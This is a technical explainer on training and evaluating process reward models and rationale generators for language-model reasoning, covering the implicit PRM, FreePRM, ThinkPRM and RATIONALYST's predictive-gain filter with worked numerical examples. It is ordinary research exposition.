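A step with log-probability −12 under the trained model and −20 under the reference scores 0.05 × (−12 − (−20)) = 0.4. Yuan and colleagues call this scorer an implicit PRM because they didn't train it to score steps.

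It isn't obvious that a slice of a whole-solution score should say anything about the step. The argument for it concerns the running total $q_t = r_1 + \dots + r_t$, which satisfies

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,\, s_{1:t})}\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\right]$$

The quantity inside the brackets is $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The continuation's part of this ratio averages to one over all the continuations that the reference model might write, which leaves the ratio for the prefix. The running total is therefore a kind of average of the final scores that could follow from this prefix, weighted towards the high ones. It lies between the plain average, which resembles a soft rollout label, and the maximum, which resembles a hard one. Computing it requires no completions.

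However, the equation holds for any two models, including untrained ones. It guarantees that the step scores agree with the model's own score for finished solutions, but not that this score is accurate.

The best version, trained on pairs of right and wrong solutions, reached 50.4 per cent on the 500 competition problems, averaged over three generators and several values of $N$. Math-Shepherd reached 47.8 with the same training data. The version with the loss above reached 48.4 and needed 38.8 times less computation than Math-Shepherd for data collection and training, but on its own it didn't beat a majority vote. A second round of training on rollout labels brought no improvement. The reference model's probabilities gave 45.8 with none of this training, so a good part of the performance was there before the training.

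Zhang and colleagues tested two released scorers of this type and found them poor at locating errors, with ProcessBench scores of about 31.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FreePRM*, take a blunter approach and give every step the label of the final answer. If a solution has nine good steps and then a slip, all ten count as wrong. To limit the damage, the scorer divides its probability among three outcomes for each step: right ($p^r$), wrong ($p^w$) and a buffer for doubtful cases ($p^b$). With $y$ as the label of the final answer, the loss is

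$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t \Big[\, y \log(p^r_t + z_t p^b_t) + (1-y)\log(p^w_t + z_t p^b_t) \Big]$$

For example, a scorer might give a correct step in a failed solution probabilities of 0.6 for right, 0.1 for wrong and 0.3 for the buffer, while the step is falsely labelled "wrong". When $z_t = 1$, the buffer's probability is added to that of the step's label, so the penalty is −log(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.92. Without the buffer, it would be −log 0.1 = 2.30. The buffer therefore makes training push less hard towards the false label.

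A scorer could satisfy every label by assigning all its probability to the buffer. The factor $z_t$ is meant to prevent this by turning the buffer on at random with probability $p^b_t$. The last step has no buffer and a larger weight $\alpha_T$, since its correctness is most closely related to the answer.

FreePRM scored 53.0 on ProcessBench. A scorer trained on the same solutions with Math-Shepherd's step labels had scored 28.9, and training on PRM800K gave 56.5. In tests on 20 per cent of the data, the buffer without either refinement gave 28.5, random switching raised this to 34.3, and the extra weight on the last step raised it to 49.1. Sun and colleagues also give a proof that switching prevents the collapse, but it seems to have a sign error. They derive a large negative gradient for the buffer probability, and minimising the loss would then increase that probability. The experiments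 are better support, but they are noisy. Training on 40 per cent of the data gave 41.7, well below the 49.1 from 20 per cent.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TrajSelector*, reused the buffer for a scorer with only 0.6 billion parameters, which takes the generator's internal activations as input instead of its text. They also ran several of the older scorers on six sets of competition problems, using 32 solutions per problem from Qwen3-8B, a newer model that writes long reasoning.

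| Method of choosing | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 46.4 |
| Scorer trained on Math-Shepherd labels | 46.7 |
| Scorer trained on PRM800K | 49.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues' released 7B scorer | 52.3 |
| Majority vote | 54.2 |
| Implicit PRM | 54.5 |
| TrajSelector | 58.8 |

The Math-Shepherd scorer did barely better than chance. These scorers learned from the shorter solutions of earlier models, which probably explains some of the drop. TrajSelector also had the advantage of training on Qwen3-8B's own output. Labels of any kind seem to become less useful as the models generating the solutions change.

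### The probability of a known answer

Trial completions estimate how likely the right answer is by generating text and counting. A language model can also compute the probability of the right answer directly. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, label a step by how much it changes that probability, compared with the change for some wrong answers. For a question $q$, step $s_i$, right answer $A$ and wrong answers $\tilde{A}_1, \dots, \tilde{A}_M$, the label is

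$$\big[\log p(A \mid q, s_i) - \log p(A \mid q)\big] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big[\log p(\tilde{A}_m \mid q, s_i) - \log p(\tilde{A}_m \mid q)\big]$$

Each bracket is a pointwise mutual information, a standard measure of how much one piece of text raises the probability of another. If "May: 48 / 2 = 24" raises the log-probability of 72 from −3.0 to −1.2 and lowers that of the wrong answers by 0.5 on average, its label is 1.8 + 0.5 = 2.3. If "May: 48 × 2 = 96" lowers the log-probability of 72 by 0.4 and raises that of the wrong answers, including 144, by 1.1 on average, its label is −1.5. Restating the April figure barely changes these log-probabilities, so its label is near zero. Lee and colleagues used four wrong answers per problem, mostly sampled from the model, and rescaled the labels to between 0 and 1 for training.

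The subtraction is essential. With the first bracket alone, the trained scorer ranked correct steps above incorrect ones 42 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. With both brackets, it did so 76.5 per cent of the time. One plausible reason is that almost any step that brings a solution nearer its end makes every answer more likely, right or wrong, and subtracting the second bracket removes this shared increase.

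Labelling 10,000 solutions this way took 84 per cent less time and 98 per cent fewer generated tokens than using eight trial completions per step. The saving in time is smaller because the model still has to read each step and answer. The scorer averaged 34.6 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.7 for one trained on rollout labels for the same solutions and 36.6 for one trained on labels that also measure progress, as Setlur and colleagues do. All three averages are low, though the scorers had a smaller base model than those of Zhang and colleagues and only 80,000 training examples.

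Labels for first steps were unreliable because the model is still far from an answer at that point. A mixed version used trial completions for the first step and answer probabilities for later steps. It scored 36.8 and still took 70 per cent less time.

This label is a text probability, as in RATIONALYST, but the text in question is an answer that someone already knows to be right.

### Scorers that write out a check

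All the scorers above output a number directly. Khalifa and colleagues built ThinkPRM to write out a check of every step instead. It also needs human labels, but far fewer. An existing reasoning model can write such checks from a prompt alone, but not very reliably. Small changes in the prompt's wording moved F1 by up to 3 or 4 points, and in some checks the model repeated itself or solved the problem again without ever giving a verdict.

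To train ThinkPRM, Khalifa and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter model, QwQ, write checks of solutions from PRM800K. They kept 1,000 reasonably short checks whose verdicts matched the human label on every step. These checks covered about 8,000 labelled steps, or 1 per cent of the dataset. They then trained other reasoning models to write similar checks. The score comes from the probability the trained model gives to the word for a correct verdict.

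In beam search on 100 competition problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of ThinkPRM beat an ordinary scorer with the same base model, trained on all 712,000 labels, by about 5 percentage points. ThinkPRM also did better in best-of-N tests outside mathematics, by 8 points on physics questions and 4.5 on programming problems. The physics set has only 86 questions, so 8 points is about seven questions.

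Human step labels still mattered here. Khalifa and colleagues also tried keeping every check whose last verdict agreed with the final answer, regardless of its verdicts on the earlier steps. This gave them almost twice as many checks (128,000 instead of 65,000), but the resulting scorer was substantially worse.

Besides the compute it needs to write the checks, ThinkPRM has two weaknesses that matter for search. Its scores cluster near 0 and 1, which makes it hard to rank several candidates that all look correct. And once it marks one step as wrong in a check, it becomes more likely to mark later steps as wrong.

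### Marked steps or known answers

Where human step labels are missing, Khalifa and colleagues suggest filtering the checks with trial completions, which again requires a known answer. FreePRM and the implicit PRM need one to label each solution, and the contrastive method needs one before it can measure a probability. *ScalePRM* calls this dependence on human labels or known answers the primary bottleneck in training step scorers.

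Proof software can supply some step labels. *LeanPRM* lists an earlier method, FoVer, that takes its labels from the formal tools Z3 and Isabelle, but this works only for reasoning that such tools can check. Gadetsky and colleagues' uPRM learns from a language model's own judgements of worked solutions, without step labels or reference answers. RATIONALYST learns largely from ordinary web documents, which aren't written as solutions to a stated problem.

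## Extracting rationales from unlabelled text

Most writing leaves out some of the reasons that connect one sentence to the next, because readers can supply them. Jiang and colleagues give an example from *Harry Potter*, in which Harry uses magic outside, against the rules, and is then punished. The passage leaves out the connecting reason, which they write as "When someone breaks the rule, he will be punished!" They argue that a language model trained on such text learns to leave out such reasons too, and can go wrong when a problem depends on them.

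RATIONALYST tries to fill in the reasons missing from a text. The researchers selected documents that seemed likely to contain reasoning, had a language model insert rationales between the sentences, discarded the rationales that didn't help to predict the text after them, and trained a rationale generator on the rest. They used LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, to write the rationales, to compute the probabilities for the filter, and as the starting point for the rationale generator.

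### Choosing the documents

The documents came from the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection that includes web pages, program code, medical papers and encyclopaedia articles. Much of it contains little reasoning, and having a language model annotate all of it would be very expensive. Jiang and colleagues therefore started with a cheaper test that compares embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a passage, such that passages with similar content get similar lists. They embedded the training sets of the reasoning benchmarks that they planned to test on and averaged the results into a single vector $m$. They then compared each document's embedding $d$ with this average by cosine similarity:

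$$\cos(d, m) = \frac{d \cdot m}{\lVert d \rVert \, \lVert m \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The filter kept documents with a similarity above 0.3 and fewer than 2,000 tokens. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.3 are about 73 degrees apart, so the similarity cut-off looks lenient, although the usual range of similarities varies between embedding models.

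This test finds documents that resemble the benchmarks in subject and style, which is only a rough guide to whether they contain reasoning. A shop's price list might pass because it resembles a word problem, while a careful argument about medieval law might fail. The average also mixes arithmetic, science questions and logic puzzles, so it may not be very close to any of them.

### Inserting the rationales

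For each selected document, the researchers gave the model a prompt with demonstrations, and the model reproduced the text with rationales inserted, each between a pair of markers. They instructed it to add a rationale at the end of every sentence to help predict future text. On the Pile, the model wrote an average of 3.3 rationales per document, so it probably skipped most sentences.

They also extracted rationales from two question-answering datasets, GSM8K and ECQA, to suit the rationale generator to their tests and to stabilise its training. ECQA consists of multiple-choice commonsense questions with written explanations. For both datasets, the model received the question and its worked answer. In one demonstration, a man starts with 58 golf balls, loses 23 on Tuesday and 2 more on Wednesday. The rationale inserted before the step "58 − 23 = 35" is that we first need to calculate how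 many he had after Tuesday. Another rationale introduces Wednesday's subtraction, and a third is that it is time to give the final answer.

When the model writes a rationale connecting one sentence to the next, its input includes both sentences. This makes the task much easier, since it's hard to explain how two sentences are connected after reading only the first. But it also lets the model copy something from the second sentence into the rationale.

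### The predictive-gain filter

Many of the inserted rationales are useless or wrong. To decide which to keep, Jiang and colleagues measured how well the model predicts the rest of the document with and without each one. The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of its probability, so a lower loss means a better prediction. For a document with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and a rationale $r$ placed just before token $x_i$, the weighted loss is

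$$L_i(r) = -\sum_{j=i}^{n} 0.9^{\,j-i} \, \log p_M(x_j \mid r, x_{1:j-1})$$

where $p_M$ is the model's probability. The weight falls by a factor of 0.9 with each token of distance from the rationale (this version takes the first weight to be 1). With $\varepsilon$ standing for an empty rationale, the filter keeps $r$ if

$$L_i(\varepsilon) - L_i(r) \ge \tau_f$$

The left side is the predictive gain and $\tau_f$ is the threshold. Jiang and colleagues print the difference with the opposite sign, as the loss with the rationale minus the loss without it. Read literally, their formula would keep the rationales that increase the loss the most, but they clearly explain in the text that a rationale has to reduce the loss by at least $\tau_f$.

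Here is the calculation for a rationale followed by only three tokens, with invented losses.

| Token | Weight | Loss without rationale | Loss with rationale | Weighted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Second | 0.90 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.27 |
| Third | 0.81 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 |

The total gain is 1.27, just enough to pass the threshold of 1.2 used for GSM8K. Most of the gain comes from the first token, whose probability rises from 0.14 to 0.37. If the rationale had lowered the second token's loss only to 1.4, the total would be 1.09 and the filter would reject it. A total of 1.09 would still pass the thresholds used for ECQA (0.5) and the Pile (0).

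In a long document, the first seven tokens after the rationale carry about half of the weight, and the first twenty carry 88 per cent. The filter therefore mostly measures how much the rationale helps predict the next sentence. A rationale that prepares for a conclusion three paragraphs later gets almost no credit for that. This is reasonable for a system that will later score single steps, but it leaves out some things people would call reasons.

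### The filter's origin in Toolformer

The filter comes from *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023), which trained a language model to use tools such as a calculator, a calendar and a search engine. The model proposed tool calls at various points in ordinary web text, a program ran the calls, and the filter kept those whose results made the following tokens easier to predict. For example, in the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test", a calculator result of 0.29 just before "29%" helps the model predict that figure.

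Toolformer's weights fall faster than those in RATIONALYST. They are in the proportions 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 for the first five tokens and zero after that. Schick and colleagues also scale them to add up to one, so thresholds from the two papers aren't comparable. With Toolformer's weights, the three-token example above would have a gain of 0.41.

Toolformer also has a stricter baseline. It compares the loss after a call and its result with the smaller of two other losses, one with no call and one with the call but no result. The second matters because a query can contain words from the text that follows. In one example, a call to divide 735 by 499 comes just before the text "1.47 (735 / 499) times hotter than it should be". The query alone probably makes some of those tokens easier to predict, so comparing against it isolates what the calculator's answer adds.

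A rationale has no separate query and result, so RATIONALYST uses only the empty baseline. Its filter therefore can't distinguish a rationale that explains the next sentence from one that merely shares words with it.

### What the filter kept

Jiang and colleagues report how many rationales the model wrote for each source and what percentage were kept. Multiplying the two gives the approximate number kept for each source.

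| Source | Documents | Rationales written | Kept (%) | Kept (number) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile: general web pages | 266,600 | 853,200 | 2.9 | 24,700 |
| Pile: Stack Exchange | 21,800 | 113,600 | 29.8 | 33,900 |
| Pile: GitHub | 19,900 | 45,800 | 2.6 | 1,200 |
| Pile: Hacker News | 5,800 | 24,400 | 9.4 | 2,300 |
| Pile: PubMed Central | 4,900 | 18,600 | 3.2 | 600 |
| Pile: Wikipedia | 4,200 | 23,000 | 7.8 | 1,800 |
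| All of the Pile | 323,200 | 1,078,600 | 6.0 | 64,500 |
| GSM8K | 7,473 | 17,566 | 19.5 | 3,400 |
| ECQA | 7,600 | 19,669 | 57.6 | 11,300 |

The model wrote about 1.08 million rationales for the Pile, of which about 65,000 were kept, or one for every five documents. GSM8K and ECQA added about 14,000 more, for a total of about 79,000.

General web pages supplied 79 per cent of the rationales written for the Pile, but more than half of those kept came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Jiang and colleagues think this is because its format is close to that of their reasoning tasks and its pages contain more reasoning. A large part of the final training data therefore comes from answers to people's questions, which are much closer to worked solutions than the average web page is.

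The threshold for the Pile was 0, so the 94 per cent of rationales that the filter removed there had all made the following text harder to predict. Many were probably poor, but interrupting the text may also have made it harder to predict. When Schick and colleagues measured the effect of a tool call, they put it before the whole text, because their model had not been trained on calls in the middle of a passage and inserting one there would have hurt its predictions.

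Jiang and colleagues also looked through some of the rationales by hand. In an appendix, they report that most "filtered" rationales describe the preceding context and don't guide future reasoning. "Filtered" could mean either removed or kept. Removed seems more likely, because the remark follows a comment on the low yield. This reading would also help explain that yield, since a summary of earlier text gives the model little new information. But elsewhere in the paper they use "filtered rationales" for those that passed the filter. If they mean the same here, most of the web rationales in the training data are summaries, and the filter kept many rationales it should have removed. They give no counts that would settle the question.

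This kind of filter often has a low yield. Schick and colleagues processed more than a million documents to get a few thousand useful calculator calls. Raising their filter's threshold from 0.5 to 2.0 cut their examples of Wikipedia searches from about 207,000 to 14,000. A similar cut would have left RATIONALYST with very few rationales from the Pile.

### Helpful but false

Better prediction is evidence that a rationale fits the text, but the text may be wrong. Suppose a web page claims that a tea contains antioxidants and therefore cures a cold overnight. The false rationale "antioxidants kill cold viruses" would make the claim about a cure easier to predict, so the filter could well keep it. The true rationale "no tea cures a cold overnight" would probably make that claim harder to predict, so the filter would reject it.

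Even the *Harry Potter* rationale is false as a general rule, since plenty of people break rules and get away with it, but it's a sensible thing to expect in that story. It may be fairest to say that the filter selects expectations about how a text will continue, some of which are also sound reasons.

A rationale can also pass without being relevant. In one example from Schick and colleagues, on a page headed "Catch this fast train to success!", their model searched Wikipedia for the phrase and got an article about a song from 1971. The result had nothing to do with the page, but it reduced the loss by 0.92. Two calls they judged useful reduced the loss by only 0.70 and 0.33, so no single threshold would keep both and reject the useless one. In their examples, the calls that reduced the loss most were still usually useful. Schick and colleagues suggest that a little noise may even help, by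 teaching the trained model not to follow every result blindly.

For GSM8K and ECQA, Jiang and colleagues checked the filter against 100 examples they had marked by hand, 50 good and 50 bad. Each example was a rationale with the text on either side of it. They set the thresholds so that 95 per cent of the rationales that passed were accurate, even though this discarded many good ones.

That figure may not hold for the full set. Suppose a threshold passes 38 of the 50 good examples and 2 of the 50 bad ones, so 95 per cent of those that pass are good. If only one in five rationales in the full set is good, the same threshold would pass 152 good ones and 32 bad ones out of every thousand, and 83 per cent of those that pass would be good. The true share of good rationales isn't known, but the filter removed four-fifths of those from GSM8K, which is consistent with a low share.

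Jiang and colleagues marked no examples from the Pile because its contents vary too much. They set the Pile's threshold to 0 instead, so the weakest test applied to the rationales from the least reliable source text.

### Giving away the next sentence

The easiest way to make a sentence predictable is to state it in advance. In the three-token example, a rationale containing the exact words to come might reduce all three losses to 0.1, for a gain of 3.89. That is about three times the gain of the rationale that passed with 1.27. Raising the threshold would therefore remove legitimate rationales before those that leak the text.

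Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, measured how strong this effect can be. (Three of them also worked on RATIONALYST, whose first author is a different Jiang.) They used yes-or-no questions that come with relevant facts written by people. For the question of whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, for example, the facts are that he is a person, that horses are bigger than people and that people can ride horses. They trained a model to predict the answers and measured how much different kinds of rationale raised the log-probability of the right answer. The human-written facts raised it by an average of 0.121. A sentence that merely stated the answer raised it by 0.673, which is almost the maximum possible gain of ln 2, or 0.693, for a question that starts at even odds.

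The remedy first uses a small model to guess the answer from the rationale alone, which identifies the words that reveal the answer. It then makes copies of the rationales with those words changed to suit other answers, and trains the final evaluator so that it can't rely on the changed words. The score for merely stating the answer drops to 0.038, while the human-written facts still score 0.115. The method needs a known answer to each question, so it can't be applied directly to a web page.

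The same experiments also give some support to the plain measure. When four language models were simply asked to explain an answer, plain predictive gain ranked them in the same order as human judges did. The measure seems to be a useful guide to quality as long as few rationales leak, or all of them leak to about the same degree.

The RATIONALYST team says it guarded against leaks by explicitly telling the model to leave answers out of the rationales. The prompts in the paper's appendices contain no such instruction, but the GSM8K demonstrations follow the rule. Each one names the quantity to calculate next without giving its value.

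The demonstration for the Pile is less careful. It uses the list of author contributions at the end of a medical paper. After the sentence on who drafted the manuscript, the inserted rationale predicts that the next roles will involve "attending doctors and result analysis", and the next two sentences name the attending doctors and the people responsible for the results. A later rationale predicts a final approval statement, which follows in the next sentence. These rationales preview the text fairly specifically and contain very little reasoning. An instruction to leave out answers wouldn't exclude them, because a list of authors' duties has no answer.

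The more recent *REER-PT* (Que, Shi and colleagues, 2026) checks for leaks separately. Like the earlier work, it uses predictive gain to choose explanatory notes for raw text, but it trains a language model on the annotated text and doesn't build a scorer. A language model checks the first drafts of the notes for target leakage, which the paper defines as repeating or closely paraphrasing words or facts from the text to come. There is also an earlier check, when the method chooses where to put a note. It skips sentences that a reader couldn't infer from the context, such as those that are hard to predict only because they contain an arbitrary name or date.

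Their measure of gain also reduces the benefit of leaking the next sentence. They place about one note per thousand tokens and average the loss evenly over all the text up to the next note. A leaked sentence of 20 tokens would make up about 2 per cent of that average, whereas RATIONALYST's weighting gives the first 20 tokens 88 per cent of the weight.

Their procedure could still let leaks back in. After the leak check, a model rewrites each note part by part, and the program keeps whichever version makes the following text easiest to predict, but they describe no second check. They do report that only 0.05 per cent of the 13-word sequences in the final notes also appear in the source document, which rules out much verbatim copying but not paraphrase. A small model trained with the annotated text did better than one trained without it on 11 of 14 benchmarks, by at most about two points, and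 worse on the three coding benchmarks. The notes therefore seem to contain something useful, but without a comparison that omits the leak check, nobody can tell how much the check contributed.

### Training the rationale generator

Jiang and colleagues turned each surviving rationale into a training example. The input is the preceding passage for web text, or the question and any preceding steps for GSM8K and ECQA. The target is the rationale, and training raises its average log-probability per token, given the input. In the clips problem, the input would be the question and the step that calculates the May figure, and the target the rationale about adding April and May.

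The model that wrote the rationale had the next sentence in its input, but the rationale generator has to produce the same words from the prefix alone. It can learn to do this when the rationale follows from the prefix. If the rationale leaked a detail from the next sentence, the training example teaches the generator to guess, and during a search such a guess could favour whichever candidate step happens to agree with it.

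The paper's original title, which it kept for a July 2025 conference, calls this process "pre-training". The title of the June 2025 revision uses "Mining Implicit Rationales" instead, which is a better description. Pre-training usually means training on enormous amounts of raw text, but here the researchers fine-tuned an existing model on 79,000 short rationales.

### How unlabelled the data are

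The method needs no marks or known answers to use the Pile documents, so in that sense the text is unlabelled. Human supervision still enters the pipeline in several places:

- LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct is an instruction-tuned model. Meta states in its description of Llama 3 that the fine-tuning data include more than 10 million human-annotated examples. RATIONALYST inherits whatever the model learned from them about explaining and following instructions.
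- The prompts contain demonstrations of where rationales go and what they should look like.
- The training sets of the benchmarks determined which documents the researchers selected. This doesn't reveal any test answers, but it does steer the web data towards the tests.
- The 100 hand-marked examples set the thresholds for GSM8K and ECQA.
- About 15,000 questions with worked answers, from GSM8K and ECQA, supplied nearly a fifth of the final rationales.

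Jiang and colleagues sometimes describe the method as working without human annotation, but the phrase in their abstract, "minimal human intervention", is more accurate. The 100 marks are far fewer than the step labels in PRM800K, and they concern the quality of rationales, so no one had to judge whether a solution step was correct.

The worked answers are the larger qualification because they are the part of the data most like the problems the system later has to solve, and they come from people who knew the right answers. The researchers trained one version of RATIONALYST without the Pile but report none trained on the Pile alone, so we know only what web text contributes when added to rationales from worked answers.

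## Ranking candidate steps with a generated rationale

The model trained on these 79,000 rationales produces text, but a search needs a numerical score for each candidate step. Jiang and colleagues add the rationale to the input of another language model and use the probability it assigns to each candidate as the score. The step scorer in RATIONALYST therefore combines two models.

### What the rationale generator learns

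Let $T$ be a prefix and $r = r_1, \dots, r_m$ the rationale that training pairs with it. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy per token,

$$-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \log p_{\text{Ra}}(r_k \mid T, r_{1:k-1})$$

where $p_{\text{Ra}}$ is the rationale generator's probability. Fine-tuning a model to write summaries or translations uses the same loss with different targets.

This loss doesn't involve candidate steps. Unlike the discriminator in GRACE, which learned from pairs of right and wrong next steps, the rationale generator never compares two steps and doesn't output a score. The released model's Hugging Face page, *Rationalyst_reasoning_datasets*, describes the input as a question and a partial solution, and the output as a rationale. Users who want to rank steps with the model have to add the scoring themselves.

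The rationales used in training also differ from those used in a search. The filter kept fewer than one rationale for every two GSM8K problems, so the training examples come from the places where a rationale helped most. During a search, the program requests a rationale at every step and can't filter them, because the filter needs the text that follows, which hasn't been written yet. A useless rationale therefore affects the scores just as a good one does.

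### Algorithm 1, line by line

The search uses language models in three roles, which are easy to confuse.

| Role | Symbol in the paper | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale generator | $M_{\text{Ra}}$ | Prefix | One rationale |
| Generator (the "agent") | $M_{\text{Agent}}$ | Prefix | Candidate steps |
| Probability model | $M$ | Prefix, rationale and one candidate | Probability of the candidate |

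At one point the paper describes the rationale generator as producing both "rationales and heuristics" (the heuristics are the scores), but Algorithm 1 makes clear that $M$ does the scoring. In the experiments, all three models start from LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. Only the rationale generator is trained further, so the other two, the generator and the probability model, are the same network.

Algorithm 1 covers two versions of the method, implicit and explicit supervision. Jiang and colleagues use the implicit version for their main results.

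- **Line 1.** Set the prefix $T$ to the question.
- **Lines 2 and 3.** Begin a round. The rationale generator reads $T$ and writes a rationale $r$.
- **Line 4.** Create an empty list for the scores.
- **Lines 5 and 6.** The generator reads $T$, without the rationale, and writes several candidate steps.
- **Lines 10 to 13.** For each candidate $x$, the probability model computes the probability of $x$ given $T$ and $r$.
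- **Lines 17 and 18.** Add that score to the list and go on to the next candidate.
- **Lines 19 and 20.** Find the candidate with the highest score and append it to $T$.
- **Lines 21 and 22.** If $T$ now contains a phrase such as "The final answer is:", return it. Otherwise, begin another round at line 3.

The remaining lines belong to the explicit version or only close a branch. The program searches greedily, keeping one of three candidates each round. Line 20 adds only the chosen step to the prefix, so the program discards the rationale and starts the next round with a new one.

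Each step is one sentence. The GSM8K prompt instructs the generator to extend the solution by a single sentence, not to repeat itself, and to finish with "The answer is:" when it is ready. For the multiple-choice questions in ECQA, the demonstrations mostly cover one answer option per sentence, and the prompt instructs the generator to analyse every option before finishing.

A program would normally use the logarithm of the score in line 13, $\log p_M(x \mid T, r)$, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of the candidate's tokens. Computing it doesn't require generating any new text, because running the model on the existing candidate gives the probability of each token.

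### One round with numbers

In the clips problem, suppose the prefix contains the question and the step "Natalia sold 48 / 2 = 24 clips in May." The rationale is still to add up the clips for April and May. The generator proposes three candidates of about equal length. The log-probabilities below are invented.

| Candidate step | Without rationale | With rationale | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| So she sold 48 clips in April and 24 in May. | −7.5 | −11.0 | −3.5 |
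| She sold 48 + 24 = 72 clips altogether. | −9.0 | −5.0 | +4.0 |
| She sold 48 + 24 = 82 clips altogether. | −13.0 | −9.5 | +3.5 |

Without the rationale, the restatement is the most probable step, about 4.5 times as likely as the correct sum. With the rationale, the correct sum is about 400 times as likely as the restatement, and the search selects the sum.

The rationale does much less to separate the correct sum from the incorrect one. It calls for an addition and both steps perform it, so their log-probabilities rise by similar amounts. Most of the gap between them exists even without the rationale, because the language model assigns a low probability to "48 + 24 = 82" anyway. If the generator hadn't proposed the correct sum, the search would have chosen the incorrect one over the restatement. That would have been worse than using no rationale, since a correct solution could easily have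 followed the restatement.

The rationales that Jiang and colleagues print from a search also name operations without giving their results, much like the GSM8K demonstrations behind the training data. One problem, from the MATH set of competition mathematics questions, asks for the product $xy$ given $2x - 9y = 14$ and $6x = 42 + y$. The rationales are, in order, to isolate $y$ in the second equation, substitute the result into the first equation, solve for $x$, use $x$ to calculate $y$, and multiply the two. These rationales could help a search choose a sensible operation, but a step that carries out the operation incorrectly would fit the rationale almost as well as a correct one.

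A person can read the rationales, which is an advantage over a scorer that outputs only a number. If the search selects a strange step, the rationale may show that the search was directed at the wrong aim. The rationale won't show why the probability model scored one of two candidates higher when both had the same aim.

### How much of the score comes from the rationale

The columns of the table correspond to a simple identity:

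$$\log p_M(x \mid T, r) = \log p_M(x \mid T) + \log\frac{p_M(x \mid T, r)}{p_M(x \mid T)}$$

The first term on the right is the candidate's log-probability without the rationale. The second is how much the rationale changes it. Since $M$ and the generator are the same network in the experiments, the first term is roughly the log-probability that the generator assigns to the step, apart from any difference in prompts.

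Jiang and colleagues say that this scoring aligns with the filter they used on the training data, and both do rely on a rationale making the right text more probable. But the filter compared the loss on the same text with and without a rationale, so a rationale got no credit for a sentence that was easy to predict anyway. The search compares different steps given the same rationale, without subtracting each step's loss without the rationale, so a step that was already probable keeps its advantage.

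The paper doesn't report how well $\log p_M(x \mid T)$ ranks steps by itself. Its baseline picks one of the three candidates at random, which gives the same result on average as sampling a single step. A search that always took the most probable of the three, with no rationale, would behave more like the generator at a lower temperature. Jiang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and mention that this does slightly worse on GSM8K than a temperature of 0. So part of the improvement on GSM8K could come from reducing the randomness in sampling. When Khalifa and colleagues ranked steps by log-probability alone in GRACE, they gained only 0.6 points over greedy decoding, but greedy decoding has no sampling noise to remove.

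The scores are also comparable only within a round. In a greedy search, all the candidates in a round share one prefix and one rationale. In a beam search, the program would have to compare steps that follow different rationales. A specific rationale such as "multiply 24 by 3" might give its step a log-probability of −2, while a vague one such as "continue the calculation" might give an equally good step −8. The beam would then favour prefixes with specific rationales, even if those rationales were unsound. Jiang and colleagues suggest using their scores in beam search and lookahead search but don't address this problem.

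### Implicit and explicit supervision

In the explicit version, the generator also sees the rationale. Line 8 appends $r$ to the prefix temporarily before the generator writes its candidates, and in line 15 the generator computes their probabilities itself. Because the generator and $M$ are the same network here, the scoring formula stays the same and the main difference is where the candidates come from. (With other models there would be a practical difference too. Implicit supervision can work with a generator that returns only text, whereas explicit supervision needs its token probabilities.)

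Jiang and colleagues compared the two versions on GSM8K and ECQA. The table also includes the accuracy of choosing a candidate at random, which they report elsewhere in the paper.

| Method | GSM8K (%) | ECQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random candidate, no rationale | 77.6 | 72.6 |
| Explicit supervision | 77.5 | 72.2 |
| Implicit supervision | 80.3 | 74.5 |

Implicit supervision did better on both, by 2.8 and 2.3 points. On GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, 2.8 points is about 37 questions. Showing the rationale to the generator did no better than random choice, which is surprising, since a hint about what to do next seems likely to help.

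Jiang and colleagues read solutions by hand, and their explanation is that flawed rationales do less damage when they affect only the scores. A generator that sees a bad rationale may write a wrong step because of it. If it doesn't see the rationale, it writes its usual candidates, and their probabilities may still favour a reasonable one. Jiang and colleagues don't say how many rationales were flawed or how many wrong answers they caused.

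A hypothetical calculation supports the explanation. Suppose a rationale is so bad that the search picks a wrong candidate whenever there is one, and that seeing it reduces the generator's rate of correct steps from 80 per cent to 20 per cent. With implicit supervision, the generator doesn't see the rationale, so all three candidates are correct 51 per cent of the time ($0.8^3$), and in those cases the rationale does no harm. With explicit supervision, all three are correct less than 1 per cent of the time ($0.2^3$).

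The same protection limits how much a good rationale can help. If the generator finds a difficult step only 20 per cent of the time on its own, at least one of three candidates is correct 49 per cent of the time, and no scoring rule can choose a correct step more often than that. If a good rationale raised the generator's success rate to 80 per cent, explicit supervision would produce at least one correct candidate 99 per cent of the time.

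Which version does better should therefore depend on how often the rationales are wrong and how often the generator needs help. LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct already solves more than three-quarters of GSM8K without a scorer, so it must get most individual steps right. Rationales on GSM8K therefore have more chances to spoil a correct step than to repair a wrong one. This might differ on problems where the generator rarely finds the right approach, but the paper compares the two versions only on these two benchmarks.

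The paper describes this experiment inconsistently. It says that one rationale generator was trained only on GSM8K rationales and another only on ECQA rationales, but the implicit results, 80.3 and 74.5, are identical to those it reports elsewhere for a single model trained on both sets. The two descriptions probably refer to the same runs, in which case one of them is wrong. This doesn't affect the comparison much as long as both versions of the method used the same rationale generator.

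### Time, computation and memory

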